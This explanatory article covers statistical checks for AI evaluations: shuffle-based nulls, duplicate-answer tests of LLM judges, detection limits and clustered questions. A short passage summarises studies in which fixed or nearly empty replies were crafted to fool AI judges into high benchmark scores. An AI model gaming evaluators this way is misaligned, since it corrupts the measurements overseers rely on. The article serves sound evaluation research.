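UtilityBench (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that weights a model's errors by the harm they could do. Several language models estimated that harm by comparing questions four at a time, and 25 people made the same comparisons for 1,500 of the questions. The models' and people's rankings had a correlation of 0.71, which could have come entirely from broad agreement that, say, errors on medical questions matter more than errors on trivia. To test this, Lei and colleagues shuffled the models' scores within 38 groups, defined by the source of the question and whether it could be answered. None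 of the 9,999 shuffles reached a correlation of 0.71, so *p* was 0.0001, the lowest value possible with that many shuffles. Models and people therefore also agree to some extent within groups, but the strength of that agreement is unclear because the paper doesn't give the average correlation of the shuffled scores.

When items are clustered, the shuffle has to keep each cluster's labels together. Suppose the 100 pairs are ten questions about each of ten documents. The human raters make the same pick for all ten questions about a document, and so does the judge. Each picks the second answer for five documents, and they agree on eight of the ten documents. Shuffling the 100 labels individually puts that 80% agreement six standard deviations above chance. But the data contain only ten independent picks. When labels are shuffled by whole document, 26 of the 252 possible arrangements give at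 least 80% agreement, so the correct p-value is about 0.10. The p-value could not fall below 1/252, however many shuffles the team ran.

Zare (2026), in *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, tested whether large pretrained networks help diagnose disease from EEG, the electrical activity measured at the scalp. One comparison, between people with Alzheimer's disease and healthy people, used 13,170 four-second segments from only 65 participants. For one of the networks, Zare shuffled the diagnoses between participants and gave all of each person's segments the same shuffled diagnosis. In a seizure-detection task, where every patient contributed segments with and without seizures, Zare shuffled the labels only within each patient.

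If a score comes from a classifier trained on the labels, each shuffle also has to include the training. A flexible classifier can fit chance patterns. An analyst who selects features or settings with the real labels, and starts shuffling only afterwards, compares a score that benefited from this fitting with scores that didn't. In the seizure task, Zare refitted everything for each shuffle, including the step that compresses the data before classification. (A classifier fitted earlier on other data can stay as it is, and only the labels of the test data need shuffling.)

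Two legitimate shuffles can lead to different conclusions. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 language models whether they could answer each question in a benchmark. For every pair of models, they checked whether the more confident one did better. On a set of general-knowledge questions, the average correlation was 0.037. This was slightly above a null that shuffled each model's confidence and results separately, so confidence carried some information. It was well below a second null, which kept each model's confidence paired with its result but shuffled these pairs across questions. The second null gives the correlation expected if each model's confidence followed its own strengths and weaknesses, independently of the other models. The comparison suggests that the models mostly shared one rough ranking of hard and easy questions, which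 is little help in deciding which model to ask.

### The best of many results

Suppose the team tries 20 prompts for its judge and reports the best. Suppose also that all 20 are worthless, that each makes the judge pick the second answer 80 times, and that the picks under one prompt are unrelated to those under another. A single prompt has a 1.8% chance of reaching 74% agreement, but there is a 31% chance that at least one of the 20 does.

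The team can correct for this by including the search in the null distribution. It shuffles the people's labels once, scores all 20 prompts against the shuffled labels, and keeps only the highest score. It repeats this *B* times and compares its best real score with the *B* best shuffled scores. In this example, the threshold that keeps false passes below 5% rises from 74% to 78%. Each shuffle must be the same for all prompts, because similar prompts tend to score well or badly together and separate shuffles would remove that correlation. The procedure works equally well for choosing the best layer of a network or the best of several settings, provided the team includes every option it tried.

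Some statistics are calculated after a search for the best match between two sets of results. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 37 language models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had them fill in the same questionnaires as those employees. One comparison used Tucker's φ, which measures how closely the underlying factors in two sets of answers match and equals 1 for a perfect match. Factors have no natural order or orientation, so analysts commonly align one solution with the other before computing φ. This alignment raises φ even when the two solutions have nothing in common, so a high value can be mistaken for a good fit. Shuffling the questionnaire items gives a null distribution that shows how high φ gets without a real match. On a questionnaire about engagement at work, φ was within the null range for 10 of the 37 models.

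A leaderboard is also a search, because it compares many pairs of models. Fifteen models form 105 pairs, and if all the models are equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level produces about five false winners on average. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) compared up to 15 open models on four multiple-choice benchmarks, with and without solved examples in the prompt. For each benchmark, they applied one cut-off to every pair, based on the largest gap expected if there were no real differences between models. This required a lead of 3.3 to 3.5 standard errors instead of the usual 2 or so.

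To check the cut-off, Li and Ni built benchmarks on which all models are equal by shuffling, within each question, which model had given which answer. This kept each question's difficulty the same, but one model could now beat another only by luck. They made 200 of these null benchmarks from each real one and found at least one false winner in 5.0% to 7.0% of them. The standard error of these rates is 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points, so they are consistent with the intended 5%.

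### Recalibrating the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In February 2026, a comparison with shuffled data changed the interpretation of a well-known finding about neural networks. A network turns an input into a long list of numbers, called a representation, at each of its layers. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which says that networks' representations converge on a shared model of reality as the networks become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. Part of the evidence was that language models' representations of captions resemble image models' representations of the matching pictures, and that the resemblance is greater for more capable language models.

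*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways in which measured resemblance can grow without any convergence. The first is width, the length of the list of numbers. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a common similarity measure, checks whether inputs that are alike in one representation are also alike in the other. Its expected value for two unrelated representations is above zero and grows roughly with the ratio of width to the number of inputs. More capable networks tend to be wider. The second is depth. Nobody knows in advance which layers should match, so researchers compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest similarity. Two networks with 30 layers each give 900 chances to find a high value.

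One shuffle deals with both problems. Gröger and colleagues randomly reassign captions to pictures, apply the same reassignment to every layer, recompute the similarity for all pairs of layers, and keep the highest. They repeat this 200 to 500 times, then sort the shuffled values together with the real one. The value 95% of the way up the list is the chance threshold τ. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is:

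*s*_cal = (*s* − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if *s* is below τ

This score uses the same formula as kappa but is stricter, because it subtracts τ, a value near the top of the range of shuffled scores, instead of their average. For the judge with 76 and 80 picks, τ is 72%, and an agreement of 74% gives a kappa of 0.24 but a calibrated score of 0.07. Gröger and colleagues also tried a version that subtracts the average, and it removed the inflation too. Dividing by the standard deviation of the shuffled scores worked less well, because those scores can be strongly skewed.

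On random data with no shared structure, raw CKA rose with width, while calibrated scores stayed at zero and the false positive rate stayed at or below 5%. In simulated networks with up to 128 layers, the highest raw similarity rose with the number of layers. It still rose when the researchers calibrated each pair of layers separately before taking the maximum, which confirms that the null has to include the search for the maximum.

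They then returned to the original setting, with 1,024 pictures and captions and 204 pairings of an image model with a language model. For each similarity measure, they computed the correlation between the language models' rank in ability and their similarity to the image models.

| Similarity measure | What it compares | Correlation with ability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Overall geometry | 0.86 | 0.45 |
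| CKA with a bias correction | Overall geometry | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | Overall geometry, after rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which inputs are closest | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Cycle nearest neighbours | Whether closeness holds in both directions | 0.85 | 0.85 |

(The Procrustes row uses a smaller set of 48 pairings, because the shuffles are expensive to compute for that measure.)

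After calibration, most of the growth in overall similarity disappears, but nearly all the growth in neighbour agreement remains. The mutual nearest neighbours measure takes the ten inputs closest to each input in one representation and counts how many are also among the ten closest in the other. For unrelated representations of any width, the expected overlap is 10 in 1,023, about 1%, so calibration removes little. The representations still agree on which inputs are close, but not on how close they are. A version of CKA that responds only to very small distances gave raw scores near 1.0, but these fell to about zero after calibration, and most pairings had p-values above 0.05. Gröger and colleagues instead propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which networks converge on shared neighbourhoods. A smaller comparison of video and language models showed the same pattern.

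All 204 pairings beat their shuffles at the 0.05 level with both the main CKA measures and the neighbour measures, most of them at the lowest possible p-value, about 0.002. So image and language models do resemble each other in overall geometry. The claim that this resemblance grows with ability lost most of its support, though linear CKA still shows a correlation of 0.45, which is hard to dismiss. The shuffle was also unrestricted, so two networks that merely separate animals from buildings would beat it, and the p-values alone don't show how detailed the shared structure is.

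### What survives a shuffle

Beating a shuffle shows that the labels matter to the score, but not why. If a judge saw the people's picks during its training, it will agree with the real labels far more often than with shuffled ones, and the p-value will be as low as the test allows. A shared preference for longer answers also helps the judge beat the shuffle, because shuffling breaks the labels' link to length along with any link to quality. Shuffling among answers of similar length would remove this confound, but only if someone had identified it beforehand.

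In an extreme case from Zare, a simple classifier used the networks' representations to predict which of two datasets an EEG recording came from. It had a perfect score of 1.000 for all five networks, where chance is 0.5. With shuffled labels, the average scores were between 0.488 and 0.506. If a study had taken all its dementia patients from one of these datasets and all its healthy participants from the other, a classifier that recognised only the dataset, perhaps from the recording equipment, would have appeared to diagnose dementia without error. It would also have scored higher than every shuffle.

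A shuffle also can't show which part of a system is responsible for its score. In a task that sorted recordings into normal, mildly impaired and dementia, Zare compared one of the pretrained networks with a copy that had random weights. The pretrained network scored 0.570 and the random one 0.667. Even random weights preserve some information about the diagnosis, so a score above the shuffled average wouldn't have been evidence that the pretraining helped.

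## Testing a judge where there is no difference to find

A team can also create a case where the null hypothesis is true by giving the judge the same answer twice. It lets the judge call a tie and counts any preference as an error. The team needs no labels, because two copies of one text cannot differ in quality.

Giving the judge two identical answers catches errors that a label shuffle misses. Suppose a judge picks the better answer in the 60 of 100 pairs where the difference is obvious, and picks the first answer in the other 40. If the first answer is better half the time, the judge agrees with people on about 80 pairs. It would agree with shuffled labels on only about 50, so it passes the shuffle test easily, and the team doesn't learn that it would pick the first of two identical answers. But a judge that always picks the longer answer will call identical answers a tie, so only the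 shuffle can catch it. If people's preferences have nothing to do with length, this judge will agree with the real labels about as often as with shuffled ones.

Food researchers have long run the same test on people. In *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008) asked consumers to compare potato chips, orange juices and cookies, and included pairs of identical samples. Most reported a preference between identical samples. In *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, Christensen, Ennis and colleagues (2014) discuss using the rate of such false preferences as a baseline for a type of product. They found that one published test that uses such a baseline produces too many false positives unless the baseline comes from a very large sample.

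### Ordinary duplicates and blank ones

In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) turned the check into a test of AI judges with a fixed pass mark. Dark current is the small current that flows in a light sensor when no light reaches the sensor. Here the term means a judge's preference between exact duplicates.

They define a judge as a configuration with six parts: the checkpoint (the trained weights), the prompt template, the rubric, the decoder settings (how the model picks words), the parser, and the software that serves the model. Changing any part creates a new judge, which needs its own test. They also set a limit of 1% on unreadable replies. One model, Devstral Small 2, got no verdict because it wrapped 211 of its 612 replies in formatting marks that the frozen parser rejected. Stripping the marks, though easy, would have changed the configuration after the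 fact.

The result also depends on which duplicates are used. In an exploratory experiment, Usami and colleagues gave each of three open models 40 comparisons of two empty answers, 40 of two answers containing only spaces, and 40 of two identical ordinary texts. Llama-3.1-8B picked a winner in all 80 blank comparisons and in none of the 40 ordinary ones. An earlier version of the paper pooled these results as 80 of 120, or 67%, which suggests that the model usually prefers one of two identical answers, even though it never did so on ordinary text. The pooled figure also depends on the mix of pairs, so the same behaviour would have given 8% with 10 blank pairs and 110 ordinary ones. Blank pairs should be counted separately, and a team can ignore that count if its system rejects blank answers before they reach the judge.

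### Preferences that follow the content or the position

All three models called a tie on every ordinary duplicate, but they did much worse on different texts of equal quality. The researchers wrote 60 pairs in which both answers met the same points on a checklist in different words, so by the checklist a tie was always the right verdict. They showed the models each pair in both orders.

If the same text wins in both orders, the preference follows the content. If the same position wins in both, so that the winning text changes with the order, the preference follows the position. A judge can also pick a winner in one order and tie in the other. Such a one-sided pair contributes one false preference, while the other two patterns contribute two each, so over all comparisons:

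false-preference rate = share following content + share following position + ½ × share one-sided

| Judge | Follows content | Follows position | One-sided | Tie in both orders | False-preference rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 58 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27 | 32 | 1 | 0 | 99.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 | 5 | 21 | 34 | 25.8% |

The two smaller models have almost the same total for different reasons. A team can remove most of Llama's false preferences by running each pair in both orders and treating contradictory verdicts as a tie. That would leave nearly half of the 14B model's false preferences, because it preferred the same text both times in 27 pairs. Those 27 are errors only if the two texts are equally good, and a shared checklist doesn't guarantee that readers would find them equally clear. A preference that changes with the order is an error even if one text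 is better. Repeating a comparison in the same order would not reveal this kind of error. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports that high stability between repeats often hides severe position bias.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early study of AI judges, found that its judges always tied on identical answers but were less consistent on similar ones. The researchers had one model answer each question twice and asked the judges to compare the two similar answers in both orders. With the default prompt, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65.0% of cases, and Claude-v1 in 23.8%.

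Newer models show a similar gap. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) ran 1,600 comparisons of identical answers with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash, and every one was a tie. They also tested pairs in which they had added source labels and citations, but no new content, to one answer. Under a plain instruction, Claude picked the answer with citations in 50.9% of comparisons and DeepSeek in 47.2% on one set of questions. Identical text is the easiest null for a judge, so a failure is informative, but a judge that passes may still prefer one of two answers that differ only in presentation.

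### How much a clean record shows

Suppose a judge makes no errors in *n* independent comparisons of duplicates. If its true error rate is *p*, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 102 comparisons, the upper bound is 2.9%. A judge with a higher true rate would produce an observed rate of zero less than 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of comparisons gives nearly the same bound. The usual standard error doesn't work here because it is zero when the observed rate is zero, which gives an interval with no width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that intervals based on this standard error are usually much too narrow for small test sets.

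To show that the rate is below 5%, a team needs enough clean comparisons for 0.95^*n* to fall to 0.05 or less. With 58 it is 0.051 and with 59 it is 0.048, so the minimum is 59. The 40 ordinary duplicates in the exploratory experiment were too few, since even 40 independent clean results leave an upper bound of 7.2%. A single error raises the minimum from 59 to 93, and two errors raise it to 124. Testing several judges at once also requires more duplicates per judge. Usami and colleagues corrected for four tests in their main study, so four clean records need at least 86 duplicates each.

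The same arithmetic applies wherever an evaluation finds nothing. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for automated evaluation, reports no false admissions among 20 components in its null condition. The upper bound on the false admission rate is 13.9%, which passed only because the tolerance had been fixed in advance at 20%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers tests that try to provoke harmful outputs, where finding none in 520 prompts gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the rate of harmful outputs. If the true rate is one in 1,000, a test of 313 prompts will find nothing 73% of the time, and getting that figure below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts.

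These bounds assume that the comparisons are independent and share one error rate, and they don't cover kinds of input missing from the test. Usami and colleagues therefore treat their bounds as working figures for a fixed set of items, not as guarantees for all the inputs the judge receives in use.

### Pairing the null with a real difference

A judge that answers "tie" to everything never makes an error on duplicates. After 102 comparisons, its error rate would have the same 2.9% bound as an excellent judge's, so the null test needs a matched test in which one answer is better.

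Telling a judge to be more cautious can make it call almost everything a tie. Zhao and colleagues built 100 pairs in which both answers were correct but one omitted or weakened a necessary step in the evidence. Two human annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 pairs. GPT-5.5 picked the complete answer in 100% of comparisons with a plain instruction, but in only 2% with the strictest of five instructions, and it tied the rest. The same kind of strict instruction had produced the desired ties on answers that differed only in their citations. Part of this drop is to be expected, because the strictest instruction tells the judge to tie when the final answers match. The next strictest is more realistic, since it allows the judge to choose between two correct answers based on missing evidence. With that instruction, GPT-5.5 still picked the complete answer in 99% of comparisons, but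 Claude fell from 100% to 71.5% and DeepSeek from 99.5% to 79%.

Ties are a problem when a judge is used to choose between answers. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, examined a judge that scored answers one at a time so that a system could keep the best of several. The judge gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt.

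In their main study, Usami and colleagues tested both abilities on the same items. They drew 102 prompts that they had not used before from RewardBench 2, a public benchmark that marks some answers to each prompt as chosen and others as rejected. They took 17 prompts from each of its six subsets. They showed the judge the chosen answer twice for the null, and the chosen answer next to a rejected one of similar length for the matched test.

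They fixed two rules before making any calls. Under the duplicates rule, the data must show that the judge states a preference between duplicates less than 5% of the time. Under the choices rule, the lower end of a one-sided 95% interval for the rate of correct choices must be at least 75%, with ties and unreadable replies counted as failures. They tested two judges, each with two instructions. The neutral instruction asks for the better answer and allows a tie if the two are substantially equivalent. The strict instruction lets the judge pick an answer only if its advantage is large enough to matter in use.

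The first four rows of the table give the results. The other four come from a later run on the same 102 items with two different judges.

| Judge and instruction | False preferences on 102 duplicates (upper bound) | Correct choices (lower bound) | Ties in 204 | Wrong choices in 204 | Rules passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, neutral | 0 (2.9%) | 82.4% (77.9%) | 1 | 35 | Both |
| Qwen2.5-32B, strict | 0 (2.9%) | 58.8% (53.9%) | 67 | 16 | Duplicates only |
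| Qwen3.6-35B, neutral | 0 (2.9%) | 87.3% (83.3%) | 3 | 23 | Both |
| Qwen3.6-35B, strict | 0 (2.9%) | 79.4% (74.5%) | 14 | 28 | Duplicates only |
| Qwen3.8, neutral | 0 (2.9%) | 90.7% (86.8%) | 1 | 18 | Both |
| Qwen3.8, strict | 0 (2.9%) | 89.7% (85.8%) | 2 | 19 | Both |
| gpt-oss-120b, neutral | 2 (6.0%) | 89.2% (85.3%) | 12 | 10 | Choices only |
| gpt-oss-120b, strict | 0 (2.9%) | 86.8% (82.4%) | 15 | 12 | Both |

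In the main study, all four combinations of judge and instruction passed the duplicates rule without an error. A team that ran only this null test would have accepted all four, but both judges failed the choices rule under the strict instruction. Qwen3.6 missed by half a point, too small a miss to suggest that it is useless. Qwen2.5 missed by more than 20 points, mostly because it declared 67 ties.

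Whether those ties are a fault depends on how bad a tie is compared with a wrong choice. The strict instruction cut Qwen2.5's wrong choices from 35 to 16. If we count its one unreadable reply as another wrong choice, the strict version is better when a tie is less than about 27% as bad as a wrong choice. That could be true if a person reviews every tie, but not if the system has to pick an answer immediately. The choices rule treats ties and wrong choices as equally bad, and Usami and colleagues describe both of their cut-offs as working rules that they did not base on the consequences of errors in any real use. A choice counts as correct if it matches the benchmark's labels, which are not a record of what people prefer.

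### Two errors in 102

With the neutral instruction, gpt-oss-120b stated a preference on two of the 102 duplicates, a rate of 2.0%. It still failed the duplicates rule, which requires the data to exclude a true rate of 5%. The upper bound on its true rate was 6.0%, and a judge with a true rate of exactly 5% would make two or fewer errors in about 11% of such tests. With only one error, the upper bound would have been about 4.6% and the model would have passed.

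The result doesn't show that the judge exceeds the limit either. A judge with a true error rate of 1% would make at least two errors in 102 comparisons about 27% of the time. The claim therefore remains unproven, and settling it would require more duplicates. gpt-oss picked the answer labelled A in both errors, but two cases are too few to show a position bias, since two random picks would match half the time.

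### An average that hides a weak subset

Usami and colleagues then froze a larger test of 485 unused RewardBench 2 items and ran it on one further judge, a compressed version of Qwen3.5-35B. The judge made no errors on duplicates under either instruction, which puts an upper bound of 0.6% on its error rate there. It chose correctly in 836 of 970 comparisons (86.2%) with the neutral instruction and 773 of 970 (79.7%) with the strict one. It passed both rules under both instructions.

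One of the six subsets, Precise IF, tests whether answers follow exact instructions. On this subset, the judge with the strict instruction chose correctly in only 58 of 154 comparisons (37.7%), compared with 715 of 816 (87.6%) on the other five. A team checking whether a model follows instructions should therefore not rely on the overall pass. Because ties count as failures, a rate below 50% doesn't mean that the judge usually preferred the wrong answer. The frozen rules covered only the total, so the subset figure is only descriptive.

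The researchers also built a null that is harder than duplicates and still needs no human labels. They wrote 96 programming tasks from eight templates, each with a reference program, a differently written program that does the same thing, and a faulty one. They proved which programs were equivalent by running them on every permitted input, 51,960 in all. Qwen3.8, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 Super judged every pair of equivalent programs a tie in both orders, and all three passed both rules under both instructions. On the programming tasks, gpt-oss made no errors on duplicates, so its result on the benchmark items did not carry over to code.

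The surrounding prompt can also affect a judge's verdicts. In an exploratory test on 32 of these tasks, the researchers showed the judge a third program that it was not allowed to choose. Under the neutral instruction, Qwen3.8's correct ties on equivalent programs fell from 100% to 86%, while its correct choices between a working and a faulty program rose from 92% to 98%.

Usami and colleagues froze the plans for the code tasks and the later run on the 102 items locally, without a third-party timestamp.

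### Replies that ignore the question

A null can also replace the system under test. A program that returns the same text for every question ignores what was asked, so its score is a baseline for an uninformative reply. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted fixed replies to three benchmarks that use an AI judge. They reached a length-corrected win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto, and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. They had designed the replies to mislead the judge, so these figures show how far someone could push the scores but don't measure what a fixed reply without that design would earn.

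Judges newer than those benchmarks' original ones had the same weakness. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that many judges, including leading commercial models, accepted some nearly empty replies as correct, while judges trained to resist such replies accepted almost none.

Evaluators can apply the same idea to the judge, using a constant rule such as always choosing the first answer or always picking the altered version. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how much a judge's verdicts depend on the wording of its prompt, needed such a check because an earlier version always put the correct answer first. Most judges scored 1.000 on that version, which reflected only the layout. The current version shows every pair in both orders, so a judge that always answers "A" scores 0.500.

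## The smallest difference a study can detect

A clean record on duplicates is weak evidence if there are few duplicates, and a comparison of two models is similarly limited by its number of questions. If model B's true score is 1 point higher than model A's, a test of 500 questions will usually miss the difference. A team can calculate this before running either model. The minimum detectable effect (MDE) is the smallest true effect that a design detects with a chosen probability, usually 80%.

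### From disagreements to the MDE

Suppose A and B answer the same *m* questions. Each question scores +1 if only B gets it right, −1 if only A does, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The average of these scores is B's lead.

Let *d* be the disagreement rate, the share of questions that exactly one of the two models gets right. The squared score is 1 on those questions and 0 on all others, so its average is *d*. If B's true lead is δ, then:

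variance per question = *d* − δ² ≤ *d*

The term δ² is usually tiny. With a disagreement rate of 10% and a lead of 4 points, including it changes the variance only from 0.1 to 0.0984. Dropping it is therefore slightly conservative, and the standard error of the lead is at most √(*d*/*m*).

A two-sided test at the 5% level needs an observed lead of at least 1.96 standard errors. If the true lead were exactly that large, the observed lead would fall short half the time. To reach 80% power, the true lead has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher, because a normally distributed result lands more than 0.84 standard errors below its average only 20% of the time. So:

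MDE = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(*d*/*m*) = 2.80 × √(*d*/*m*)

With a disagreement rate of 10%, the MDE is 8.9 points for 100 questions and 4.0 points for 500. The MDE is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many. The table gives the number of questions needed for 80% power.

| Disagreement rate | To detect 3 points | To detect 1 point | To detect half a point |
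|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 436 | 3,920 | 15,680 |
| 10% | 871 | 7,840 | 31,360 |
| 20% | 1,742 | 15,680 | 62,720 |

These figures come from *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (Zhuang, Li and Fan, 2026), which adapts a matched-pairs calculation that statisticians have used since the 1960s.

An analyst who ignores the pairing gets a much larger MDE. If two models with accuracies near 70% answered separate sets of questions, the variance would be 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.42, instead of *d*. The MDE would be 18.1 points for 100 questions per model and 8.1 points for 500. Pairing lowers the MDE because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. If the models' mistakes were unrelated, they would disagree on 42% of the questions and pairing would not reduce the MDE.

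### A significant lead below the MDE

Suppose models A and B answer the same 500 questions. Both are right on 333 and both are wrong on 117. B alone is right on 33 and A alone on 17. A scores 70.0% and B 73.2%, a gap of 3.2 points. They disagree on 50 questions, or 10%, so the MDE is 4.0 points.

The standard test for such data, McNemar's test, uses only the 50 disagreements. If the models are equally good, each disagreement is a coin flip. Fifty flips give a split at least as uneven as 33 to 17, in either direction, with probability 0.033. B's lead is therefore significant even though it is smaller than the MDE. (Treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions would give a p-value of about 0.26.)

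An observed lead can be smaller than the MDE and still be statistically significant. The MDE describes the study's design. It is the size a *true* lead must have for 80% of such studies to detect it. An *observed* lead only has to reach 1.96 standard errors, which is 2.8 points here. This threshold is about 70% of the MDE in any study with these settings, because the MDE is 2.80 standard errors and 1.96/2.80 = 0.70. The exact coin-flip calculation is slightly stricter. A split of 32 to 18 has a p-value of 0.065, so 33 to 17 is the narrowest split of 50 that passes.

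Requiring the observed gap to exceed the MDE amounts to using a p-value cut-off of about 0.005 instead of 0.05. It also reduces the study's power. If B's true lead were exactly 4.0 points, about 80% of such studies would find a significant difference at the 0.05 level, but only half would observe a lead of 4.0 points or more.

### Why weak designs exaggerate

A significant lead from a weak design is still a poor estimate of the effect's size. With 500 questions and 10% disagreement, no lead below about 2.8 points can be significant. If the true lead is 1 point, the study detects it only when chance inflates it to nearly three times its true size or more. The table shows the effect of this selection for the same design, using the normal approximation.

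| True lead (points) | Power | Average size of the significant leads (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 3.4 |
| 2 | 29% | 3.7 |
| 3 | 56% | 4.0 |
| 4 | 81% | 4.5 |
| 5 | 94% | 5.2 |

When the true lead is 1 point, about 3.5% of the significant results wrongly favour A. The observed lead of 3.2 points could easily come from a true lead of 1 or 2 points, so a team planning a follow-up should not assume that the true lead is 3.2 points.

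The exaggeration ratio is the factor by which statistically significant results overstate the true effect. In a simulated low-power experiment in *Statistical methods for linguistic research* (2016), it was about five. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) found in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* that underpowered experiments were widespread in language-processing research, and warned that significant improvements from small samples would tend to exaggerate or reverse the true effect.

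A recent audit of video models allows a direct check because it compares small samples with a full set. A model cannot take in every frame of a long video, so developers have proposed many methods for choosing a few. In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, Lin (2026) tested several of these methods against evenly spaced frames. With 200 questions, a common size in this field, the MDE was 8.3 to 10.4 points, depending on which two methods Lin compared. Papers typically report gains of 1 to 5 points from a few hundred questions.

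Lin then ran the same comparisons on all 900 questions. One method, which also gave the model a transcript, led by 6.5 points on the first 200 questions and by 1.7 on the full set. Two of the other three comparisons also shrank, and the last changed sign. Lin had used those 200 questions during development, so tuning may explain part of the inflation. But chance alone can also substantially change results from 200 questions. When Lin drew 20,000 random subsets of that size from the full results, 35.8% of them reversed the direction of the effect.

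### A template for quantization benchmarks

Zhuang and colleagues wanted to make the MDE part of the plan for studies of quantization. Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits, so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Developers usually report that accuracy hardly changed, without saying how large a change their test could have detected. The proposed pre-registration has five lines:

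1. The items behind the comparison, and whether the claim concerns one subset or all subsets combined.
2. The significance level and the power, for example 5% and 80%.
3. An upper limit on the disagreement rate, with a reason for it.
4. The MDE that follows from the first three lines.
5. A commitment to keep a record of every answer, report both kinds of disagreement, and recalculate the MDE if the disagreement rate turns out too high.

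The third line is the hard one, because nobody knows the disagreement rate before the run. The fifth covers a bad guess, but its rule is strict because the team must compare its limit with the upper end of a 95% interval for the measured rate. In the example of 33 and 17, the measured rate is 10%, but the interval extends to 12.9%. A team with a registered limit of 10% would have to declare a violation and raise its MDE from 4.0 to 4.5 points. To stay within that limit, it could have no more than 36 disagreements in 500 questions. A sensible team would therefore register a limit well above the rate it expects.

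Zhuang and colleagues illustrated the method by comparing the 16-bit and 4-bit versions of four open models on four benchmarks, for 16 comparisons in all. Each comparison used 500 questions, in five subsets of 100. The changes in accuracy ranged from a loss of 3.2 points to a gain of 1.0. With an assumed disagreement rate of 10%, all 16 changes were smaller than the MDE of 4.0 points. With a rate of 5%, the MDE falls to 2.8 points, and the largest loss exceeds it. OPT-2.7B, a small model from 2022, had that loss on a set of questions about what a pronoun refers to.

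Nobody can say which rate is right because the study didn't keep records of individual answers. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the results as a worked example. Without those records, they could not measure the disagreement rate or run McNemar's test, so their study could not satisfy the fifth line of the template.

They also recommend reporting any effect below the MDE as "not power-distinguishable", which has the problem described above. OPT's loss of 3.2 points on 500 questions is the same size as B's lead. It exceeds the MDE only if the disagreement rate is below about 6.5%, but it is significant at any rate up to about 13%. Between those rates, the recommended label would understate a significant loss.

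A better reason to be cautious about the OPT result is that it is the largest of 16. If quantization had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a roughly 40% chance of at least one reaching a p-value of 0.033. Unlike the MDE, a correction for the number of comparisons deals with this problem.

The eight comparisons on the two larger models, each with about 7 billion parameters, suggest that the assumed disagreement rate of 10% was too high for them. All eight showed a loss of between two and four questions out of 500. At a 10% rate, each loss would have had a standard error of 1.4 points, and eight results would hardly ever have landed within 0.4 points of one another. The true rate was probably much lower, and so was the MDE. The records would also have shown the true rate.

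The MDE in the template accounts only for chance in the choice of questions. In a side test on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, changing the prompt's format moved a model's accuracy by 2 to 10 points. Each format was tested on only 50 questions, so a 10-point range is a difference of five answers. Even so, Zhuang and colleagues' advice to settle on one prompt before comparing versions of a model is reasonable.

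### Clustered questions and repeated runs

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, which they aren't when several share a document or a topic. The usual correction is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*k* − 1) × ρ

Here *k* is the number of questions in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between the score differences of two questions in the same cluster. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the number of independent questions that would be equally informative. Clustering multiplies the MDE by the square root of the design effect.

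Suppose the 500 questions were ten questions about each of 50 documents, with a correlation of 0.2 within each document. The design effect is 2.8, so the test is about as precise as one with 179 independent questions. The MDE rises from 4.0 to 6.6 points, and the p-value for 33 against 17 rises from about 0.03 to about 0.18.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a sample-size formula and standard errors for paired and clustered questions in language model evaluations. The clustered formula sums the correlations observed within each cluster. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out that a single value of ρ is only an average, which can mislead if some passages have nearly redundant questions and others don't.

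Repeated runs of the same question also form a cluster. Suppose a team runs both models ten times on each of the 500 questions, and the correlation between runs of the same question is 0.5. The 5,000 pairs of answers give about as much precision as 909 independent pairs, so the MDE is 2.9 points. A team that treated all 5,000 as independent would report an MDE of 1.3 points. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, includes clustered standard errors to prevent this mistake.

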